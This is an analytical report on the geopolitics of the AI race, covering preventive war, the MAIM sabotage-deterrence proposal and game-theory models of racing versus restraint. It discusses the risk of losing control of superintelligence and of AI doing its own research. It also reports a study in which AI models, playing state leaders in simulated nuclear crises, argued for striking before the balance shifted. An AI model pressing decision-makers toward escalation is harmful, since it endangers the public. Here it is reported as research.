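Recent data suggest that AI progress has sped up, but they are only weak evidence about national power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures measure log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and a lower value means better prediction. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about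 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

This might be a lasting acceleration or a single jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Broader measures of ability also show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note.

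Even a lasting acceleration would not shift the balance between states if rival states accelerated too. The figures come from one American company and don't show whether the gap with Chinese developers is growing. A worried government would need to know that, but it is much harder to measure.

Fearon himself now doubts that even a wide gap in AI would produce the military shift his model requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons have largely cut the link between a state's wealth and its ability to survive. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a serious conflict between great powers. Fearon thinks such a conflict now resembles an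 auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

If he is right, D's prospects tomorrow are much better than a 10% chance of winning would suggest. R may have a thousand times D's wealth and still be unable to dictate terms on anything vital to D. Others fear that AI could locate hidden missile launchers and submarines, or build a defence that no missile could get through. Fearon replies that a state can add decoys, change its plans at random, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities, and that nobody could properly test a plan for a perfect first strike. His reply seems persuasive for AI in the near future but less so for superintelligence, whose limits are hard to know. A nervous government might attack before it learns who is right.

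### Who would attack, and when?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, and found that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than an attack to prevent one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

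The bargaining model can explain why a leader would attack a follower, the reverse of the usual scenario in which a desperate follower attacks the leader. A state with the only AGI loses a great deal of power when a rival gets its own, and until then it may be able to attack with little loss to itself. A follower has to attack a stronger opponent, often before it has clear proof of what that opponent can do.

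The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND as saying that the risk of preventive war depends on the nature of the expected power shift, the effectiveness and costs of different preventive strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. RAND finds the odds of attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever is first. This complicates Drexler's argument, because he wants leaders to recognise that explosive growth is coming. His argument works only if they believe this without also believing that whoever gets there first will keep the advantage.

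Some much bleaker forecasts assume that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. In these forecasts, if progress is predictable or the leader's work is easy to observe, the follower eventually realises that waiting means total defeat and attacks the leader's research programme, starting a great-power war. This is the two-period example with tomorrow's chance of winning set close to zero, and it depends on AI overwhelming every other source of power. Diffusion or a secure nuclear force would prevent this sequence, as would a follower's doubt that its attack would succeed.

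In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do. She thinks quick and reasonably open development would reduce the risk of miscalculation. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, replies in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war, private information. Two governments that could clearly see a power shift coming would still face the other, the commitment problem, and might even fight sooner.

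There are practical reasons to expect restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would leave them with no reason to attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A state might prefer covert sabotage. The proposed deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) includes both covert sabotage and open strikes on data centres.

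The paper is less reassuring about a crisis in which one side's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Taiwan increases the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a dispute over Taiwan's status into a dispute over future power, which is one of the cases Powell's argument covers.

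Governments may also ask AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. One model playing a rising power wrote that "this opportunity may not come again". But that claim was explicit in the scenario it was given, so the result is weak evidence that AI would see a closing opportunity where none existed. It does suggest that an AI adviser may not question a briefing that stresses urgency.

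### The record of preventive attack

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, since a bomb also changes what a rival can do and takes years to build. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when the two had fought before, when a highly autocratic government was seeking the bomb, and when the two states' foreign policies were far apart. Each of these conditions gives a state reason to expect that peace would go badly for it once its rival had the bomb.

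Many past attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars that had already begun. Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, when it was not in active combat with either country. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. Success could be temporary, as Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear weapons effort after the Osirak attack.

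The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, the kind of position RAND considers most dangerous. Some American officers wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Truman did not. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, the American policy paper NSC 68 considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC 68 estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet leadership surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It also said that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. That summer, the administration disowned a speech in which the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, favoured starting a war to secure peace. President Eisenhower raised the question again in private in 1953, but his government formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

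American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the idea of acting together with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, and that a strike might only delay China's programme. China tested its bomb the next month. Five years later Soviet officials asked American ones how they would react to a Soviet strike on China, and got no encouragement.

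In these cases, leaders doubted that an attack would work for long, feared the war that might follow, or decided they could accept the shift. Bargaining theory would predict restraint under all three conditions. But leaders can also overestimate a shift and attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, preemptive and preventive attack were widely debated in American policy (RAND, 2006). The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly to deny it weapons of mass destruction that inspectors later found it did not have. An AI programme is easier to hide or exaggerate than a reactor, so this kind of mistake could be more likely with AI.

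The first two reasons for restraint apply strongly to AI. Trained models are easy to copy and the researchers would probably survive an attack on a data centre, so an attacker might gain only a few months. The United States and China could also destroy each other's cities in retaliation. The third reason is less certain to apply. Johnson's advisers could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it would help China deter an attack but would not let it rule other countries. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would not have that reassurance.

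## Would the threat of sabotage keep rivals in check?

Such a government might still stop short of war. It could threaten to disrupt its rival's most dangerous AI projects, hoping to deter the rival from attempting them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

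### The proposal

A state watching its rival build superintelligence may fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, or that it will lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including its own allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a capable state would interfere before the project succeeded. They think this is already the default, and they recommend making it more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that responses to their paper have confused the prediction with the recommendation. States could end up sabotaging each other whether or not anyone thought it wise.

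The proposed responses start with covert, limited interference and become more open and more damaging if the rival carries on, up to military strikes on AI facilities and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. The threat is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own, because starting one might turn a developer's lead of a few months into an enormous one.

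Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect threats to lead to agreements. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, since states can rely on their own spies and means of disruption. But each side can also use the threat to press the other for inspections. The two sides could then agree on limits, with inspectors gradually replacing spies and the threat of disruption remaining as enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. They want deterrence to hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

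### A line that both sides can see

For the threat of sabotage to deter a state, the state has to know roughly what would provoke its rival, and the rival has to notice when it happens. The rival's threatened response must be believable and effective, and holding back must leave the state better off than going ahead. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against a similar checklist. It agrees that states will respond if a rival is building superintelligence, but finds that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for sabotage that anyone could monitor.

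Fully automated research is a very late place to draw the line, because little time may remain between crossing it and gaining an overwhelming advantage. The line is also blurred, since a laboratory whose AI does 60% of the research one year and 70% the next never does anything that obviously justifies an attack. A government cannot easily forbid the dangerous ability alone, because a model that gets better at programming in general probably gets better at AI research too. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after its main training, in ways they did not foresee.

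Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Talks could make the line clearer over time, and if talks failed, early, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

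The comparison with the power grid is only partly apt. A national blackout is sudden and obvious, while AI research becomes automated gradually. States also have little to gain from blacking out a rival in peacetime, but much to gain from better AI.

A rival's progress is also hard to detect, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Detection is harder still because the work is spread across many laboratories and sites, and a state that fears sabotage has good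 reason to understate its progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise treats the difficulty of seeing the threshold as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects, so nearly three in four of its alarms would be false.

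Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections under their proposal would improve it. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to get inspectors in, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see until they arrive. It could threaten other assets to get them in, but states have good reason to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would misread each other even without MAIM, but having attacks prepared in advance would make a misreading more dangerous.

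MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, both of which are much easier to see. But an earlier line would also delay useful AI, and with it the abundance that Drexler expects to make rivals less hostile.

### How much sabotage could achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined developer. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Computing hardware is spread over different sites and operators, so an attack would probably reach only some of it. In two sets of tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued AI development at a slower pace. These exercises are a small sample, and players don't face the consequences that real leaders would.

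In the RAND critique *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the more violent steps on the ladder. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the task is much smaller, because leading projects depend on a few enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. Protecting all of this would take time and money away from research. The two estimates differ partly because they concern different aims, and stopping one leading project for some months is far easier than destroying a country's capacity to build AI.

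*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that states could stabilize the standoff by increasing both visibility and their capacity for sabotage. But developers could also make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

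This advice is difficult to follow because *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can penetrate may be open to skilled thieves as well.

### What a state gains by holding back

Rehman and colleagues object that the threat might not deter a state even if sabotage worked well. Giving up its project would be about as great a loss as having it sabotaged, so the state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it could push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. If the state pressed on regardless, its rivals would at least learn its intentions.

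The objection is much weaker if a state is rewarded for restraint. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would give the state 1,000 units and a failed one would leave it with 1. Let R be the number of units it gets by holding back, and u its utility function. Sabotage deters the state when the chance that sabotage would succeed is above (u(1,000) − u(R)) / (u(1,000) − u(1)). The table shows this threshold for several values of R.

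| What the state gets by holding back | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | 90% | 33% |
| 500 | 50% | 10% |

The first row shows the RAND objection, in which only the certainty of failure would deter anyone. In the last row, the state expects an equal share of vast growth. If it has logarithmic utility, a one-in-ten chance that sabotage succeeds is enough to deter it. Abundance could therefore make a weak threat sufficient, but only if the restrained state expects to share in it.

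A state also has to believe its rival is holding back. If there is a 10% chance the rival is secretly making its own bid, which would leave the restrained state with 1 unit, the 10% threshold rises to 19%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold rises to 55%. Poor visibility therefore weakens deterrence both by hiding violations and by making restraint less attractive.

In its simplest form, MAIM includes no such reward, since each side only threatens the other. Delaney suggests how one might arise. The United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. But a Chinese government worried enough to take that risk would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

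### Striking first

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. A country that can hit back after any attack doesn't need to act early, so it can wait out a false alarm. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government is pressed to act while it is still unsure. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

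Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics such as Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, wrongly judge MAIM as a system of retaliation. They compare it instead with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both could. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Anonymous sabotage may frighten a developer, but it makes a poor warning. If a training run fails for no clear reason, the developer may blame a software fault and carry on, unaware that its rival has escalated.

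Arnold argues that fear could escalate because each side suspects that the other will attack it if it seems close to superintelligence, which gives each a reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues, who fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", add that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block any later attack. A trailing state that believed this would want to attack early, on less evidence.

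Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates these pressures and that MAIM gives states a way to manage them. They think that without it, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is a fair defence of the talks, inspections and gradual steps they propose, but a weaker defence of preparing the attacks, since states could adopt most of the other measures without preparing any.

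### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr sets out his own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", which keeps several of those measures but drops the threat of pre-emption. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that others did not fear subjugation. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and wider society resilient by dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate through disruption. An attacker could then expect retaliation and little gain.

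*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a companion proposal from RAND, also emphasizes resilience. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr and Hendrycks give almost opposite advice about data centres because they expect different kinds of progress. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come through many small steps, reach some fields long before others, and often take years to produce practical advantages. No state would then gain control over all the others at a single moment, and the larger danger would be a growing number of separate threats, such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks. Hendrycks expects a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, that could leave rivals far behind before they had time to adapt.

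If Hendrycks is right about how fast AI could advance, the promises Mazarr proposes face the commitment problem, and resilient data centres would make a runaway project harder to stop. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, and that a belief in sudden change could be dangerous even if it were false. The transition to his plan would also be risky, because a rival that saw American facilities moving out of reach might attack while it still could. It would be safer for both sides to protect their facilities gradually than for one to rush, but that requires some of the trust the plan is meant to build.

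### Between cooperation and conflict

Governments have shown few signs of adopting MAIM's logic. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) notes that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This suggests alarm was growing in Beijing, but a warning about infrastructure is not a threat against American AI projects.

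Delaney considers a scenario in which the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would refuse to back down, which could mean anything from a project that continued behind better defences to a major war. The 25% estimate may be too low, since a state whose threat worked perfectly would never have to carry it out.

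A standoff of this kind could settle into either cooperation or conflict. If the rivals accepted inspections and shared the gains, it would resemble an arms control treaty with unusually harsh enforcement. Otherwise, it would be a slow conflict in which each side damaged the other's projects and hid its own. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that conflict can prevail in a simple model of the race even though cooperation would produce more growth. Conflict is also more likely at first, because states can start sabotage alone and in secret, while inspections need the consent of the country being inspected.

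## What do game-theory models of the AI race predict?

Whether two rivals settle into that kind of slow conflict depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Game theory studies such choices by listing each side's options and assigning a number, called a payoff, to how much each side values the result of every combination. Writers on AI mostly argue about two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. To cooperate, rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, while rivals in a stag hunt need only enough confidence in each other.

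### Drexler's payoff table

In *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on pressing a rival towards an outcome that benefits both sides, Drexler gives great powers two options. They can cooperate by building defences that would make everyone secure, or seek domination through offensive superiority. The payoffs he assigns are below, with the state's own payoff first.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
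|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| State seeks domination | 100, −100 | "±100?" for both |

Drexler writes that informed and rational states would choose mutual cooperation if they had confidence in each other. But his payoffs, taken literally, make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, domination is worth 100 and cooperation 95. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating brings a certain −100, while seeking domination too offers at least some chance of 100.

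This result assumes that a lone bid for domination is certain to succeed, but Drexler doesn't believe any bid is. He gives no odds, so the calculations that follow are this report's own. Suppose that a bid against a cooperating rival might fail and leave the bidder at −100, perhaps because it starts a war or the bidder loses control of its AI. A 2.5% chance of failure cuts the value of the bid to 95 (0.975 × 100 − 0.025 × 100), the same as cooperation. Any higher chance of failure turns the game into a stag hunt.

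A very small risk of failure is enough to escape the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation may still require a lot of trust. With a 5% chance of failure, a lone bid is worth 90. If mutual competition is worth −50, a state that cooperates rather than competes gains only 5 if its rival cooperates and loses 50 if its rival is hostile. Cooperation is then the better choice only if the rival is at least 91% likely to cooperate. The next table gives this minimum for other assumptions.

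| Chance that a lone bid fails | Mutual competition worth 0 | Mutual competition worth −50 | Mutual competition worth −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 87% | 77% | 40% |
| 25% | 69% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 51% | 34% | 10% |

States need less trust to cooperate when a bid is more likely to fail. They also need less when mutual competition is worse, because a state that already expects a ruinous race has little more to lose by being betrayed.

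Drexler values cooperation only slightly below domination, at 95 against 100, because he expects extra wealth to matter little to anyone already very rich. He concedes in a footnote that this may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or regaining sacred land. If a leader valued domination at 150, cooperation would look as good as a lone bid only if the bid had a 22% chance of failure.

The payoff of −100 for a betrayed cooperator may be too pessimistic, since it implies that the state's defences would fail completely. If they limited the loss to −40 instead, with mutual competition at −50 and a 5% chance that a lone bid fails, the state would do better by cooperating whatever its rival did, so it would not need to trust its rival.

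Drexler thinks strategists overlook this option because they assume that mutual security is technically impossible and that no state will accept subordination, which makes competition look like the only realistic choice. He lists distrust and institutional inertia as further obstacles. Judging by the 91% figure, distrust alone could be enough to block it, even if both governments agreed with his essays.

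### Does racing endanger the racer?

Models of the race disagree mainly about whether a state that races puts itself in danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves that danger out, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control a later one. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, doing more of it can only make a country less secure, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. This prisoner's dilemma follows directly from leaving out the danger that racing poses to the state itself.

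In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They argue that such an advantage would require a sudden jump in the system's abilities, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system able to defeat any army could kill its makers if they lost control of it.

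Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers. A rival that saw superintelligence coming might attack, and the few people who controlled the finished system could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that states face a stag hunt, and that anyone who thinks superintelligence is important enough to race for should also consider the race too dangerous.

Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their argument, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance that the rival also shows restraint is above about 11%. That supports their claim that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

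Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with survival would build it. Such a state would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build it. If the risks of war and a domestic seizure of power raised the total risk of racing to 40%, 60% confidence would be enough. Their conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, but they decline to estimate the likelihood of losing control, which is the largest part of that danger.

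The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the size of the danger determines which game the rivals are playing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

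If a rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears the shared loss whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too.

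Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If the cost is 40, restraint is worthwhile as long as the rival is at least 40% likely to hold back too (16/40).

In this model, Drexler's abundance would raise B, the payoff for coming second. If B were 90, accelerating would be worth only 2, and even a small shared cost would produce a stag hunt. But if growth multiplied both A and B by a thousand, the advantage of coming first would also be a thousand times larger. So abundance helps only if the second country gets a good share or if extra wealth loses its value, the same conditions that decided whether abundance weakened the motive to fight.

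### Is catastrophe worse than defeat?

Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country does as much damage as two, though they acknowledge that two might be more dangerous. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the danger depend on how careful the winner was. In their model, a state that pauses while its rival races might still prevent a catastrophe, because the cautious state might win.

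In the model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one, but it is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for both sides.

For two equal rivals who are fairly sure how capability translates into victory, the formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between the two, they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if the other is likely enough to pause too. The likelihood required falls quickly as C rises. By this report's calculation, it is 79% when C is 2, 48% when C is 3, and 20% when C is 5.

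The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because a state that pauses in this model is still developing AI, slowly and with perfect safety, and can still reach superintelligence first. Under a true moratorium, neither side would reach it, so leaders who badly wanted superintelligence would find a moratorium less attractive than the model's pause.

Katzke and Futerman assume that a state focused on survival considers total subjugation by a rival as bad as human extinction. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that assumption would make C zero, and both sides would race. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result only because they also count the dangers of war and of a domestic seizure of power. If leaders set those dangers aside, self-interest supports a moratorium only when they think extinction is much worse than foreign rule. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when he discussed whether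 the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are moving in this direction. They cite open letters from researchers, new government safety institutes and an American poll in which 61% said AI posed risks to humanity. This is weak evidence about C, because people can worry about AI and still think a Chinese victory would be worse. A companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

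### Sabotage and repeated choices

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root, models a different form of defection, in which rivals sabotage each other. In his first game, conflict prevails because each rival does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when he adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to more actors.

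Root's first game is a problem for Drexler's argument, because neither side cooperates even though the cooperative outcome is the richest one. A larger economy doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma if each side still gains by defecting. Root, like Abraham and colleagues, gets cooperation by adding a loss that falls on both the country that defects and its rival.

Root lists repeated play among the factors that increase instability, but in the model by Abraham and colleagues it can sustain cooperation, even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Countries in that model choose their pace again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. The threat works only if each side notices when the other cheats and there are later rounds in which to punish it.

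For example, suppose accelerating is worth 16 in the race and the shared cost is 6, so a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, ordinary AI brings 5 to each country if both go slowly, 4 to each if both accelerate, and 6 to a country that accelerates alone. By the RAND formula, the threat of punishment works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 40%. Above that, each country expects too few later rounds for punishment to matter.

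Restraint could therefore break down just as AGI gets close. Drexler suggests that states could compete first and turn to cooperation late, once the risks and opportunities are clearer. In this model, the threat of retaliation would be weakest at that point. Late cooperation could still succeed if leaders by then saw the shared harm as much larger than before.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh describe them as companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced competitor gets ahead of that knowledge. Both competitors always race if the risk is low, but the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either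 pattern can sustain itself, as in a stag hunt.

The risk of disaster may have to be high before the companies slow down. Two equal companies prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra yearly growth in profit from racing. If racing made profits grow ten percentage points faster, both would rather race at any risk below about 10% a year. These companies care only about their own lost profits, and a government that cared about its citizens' lives should accept far less risk. Faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain, but even if it is very fast, the companies may still race if each expects a race.

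### Does uncertainty restrain?

Most of these models assume that each side knows the payoffs and roughly how strong its rival is. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that real governments will know much less, and that this uncertainty should make them cautious. Even experts disagree about what current AI can do. New methods can suddenly cut the computing power a model needs, and AI that speeds up research makes the next advance harder to predict. Governments also can't be sure what their rivals have stolen. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon, discovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years.

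Drexler adds that technology often performs unexpectedly in war, and that a clash between AI systems might involve new weapons and tactics. In terms of his payoff table, this uncertainty raises the chance that a bid for domination fails. If a government thought a lone bid had an even chance of failing, and mutual competition was worth −50, it would need to be only 34% confident that its rival would cooperate, instead of 91%.

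Formal models support part of this argument. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubling the uncertainty about how capability translates into victory lowers the two thresholds for C from about 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners to gain a small lead is less worthwhile if that lead no longer makes a win likely.

But the effect depends on what governments are uncertain about. They may not know how much the race will depend on luck, how strong their rival is, or what their rival intends, and not all of these uncertainties encourage caution.

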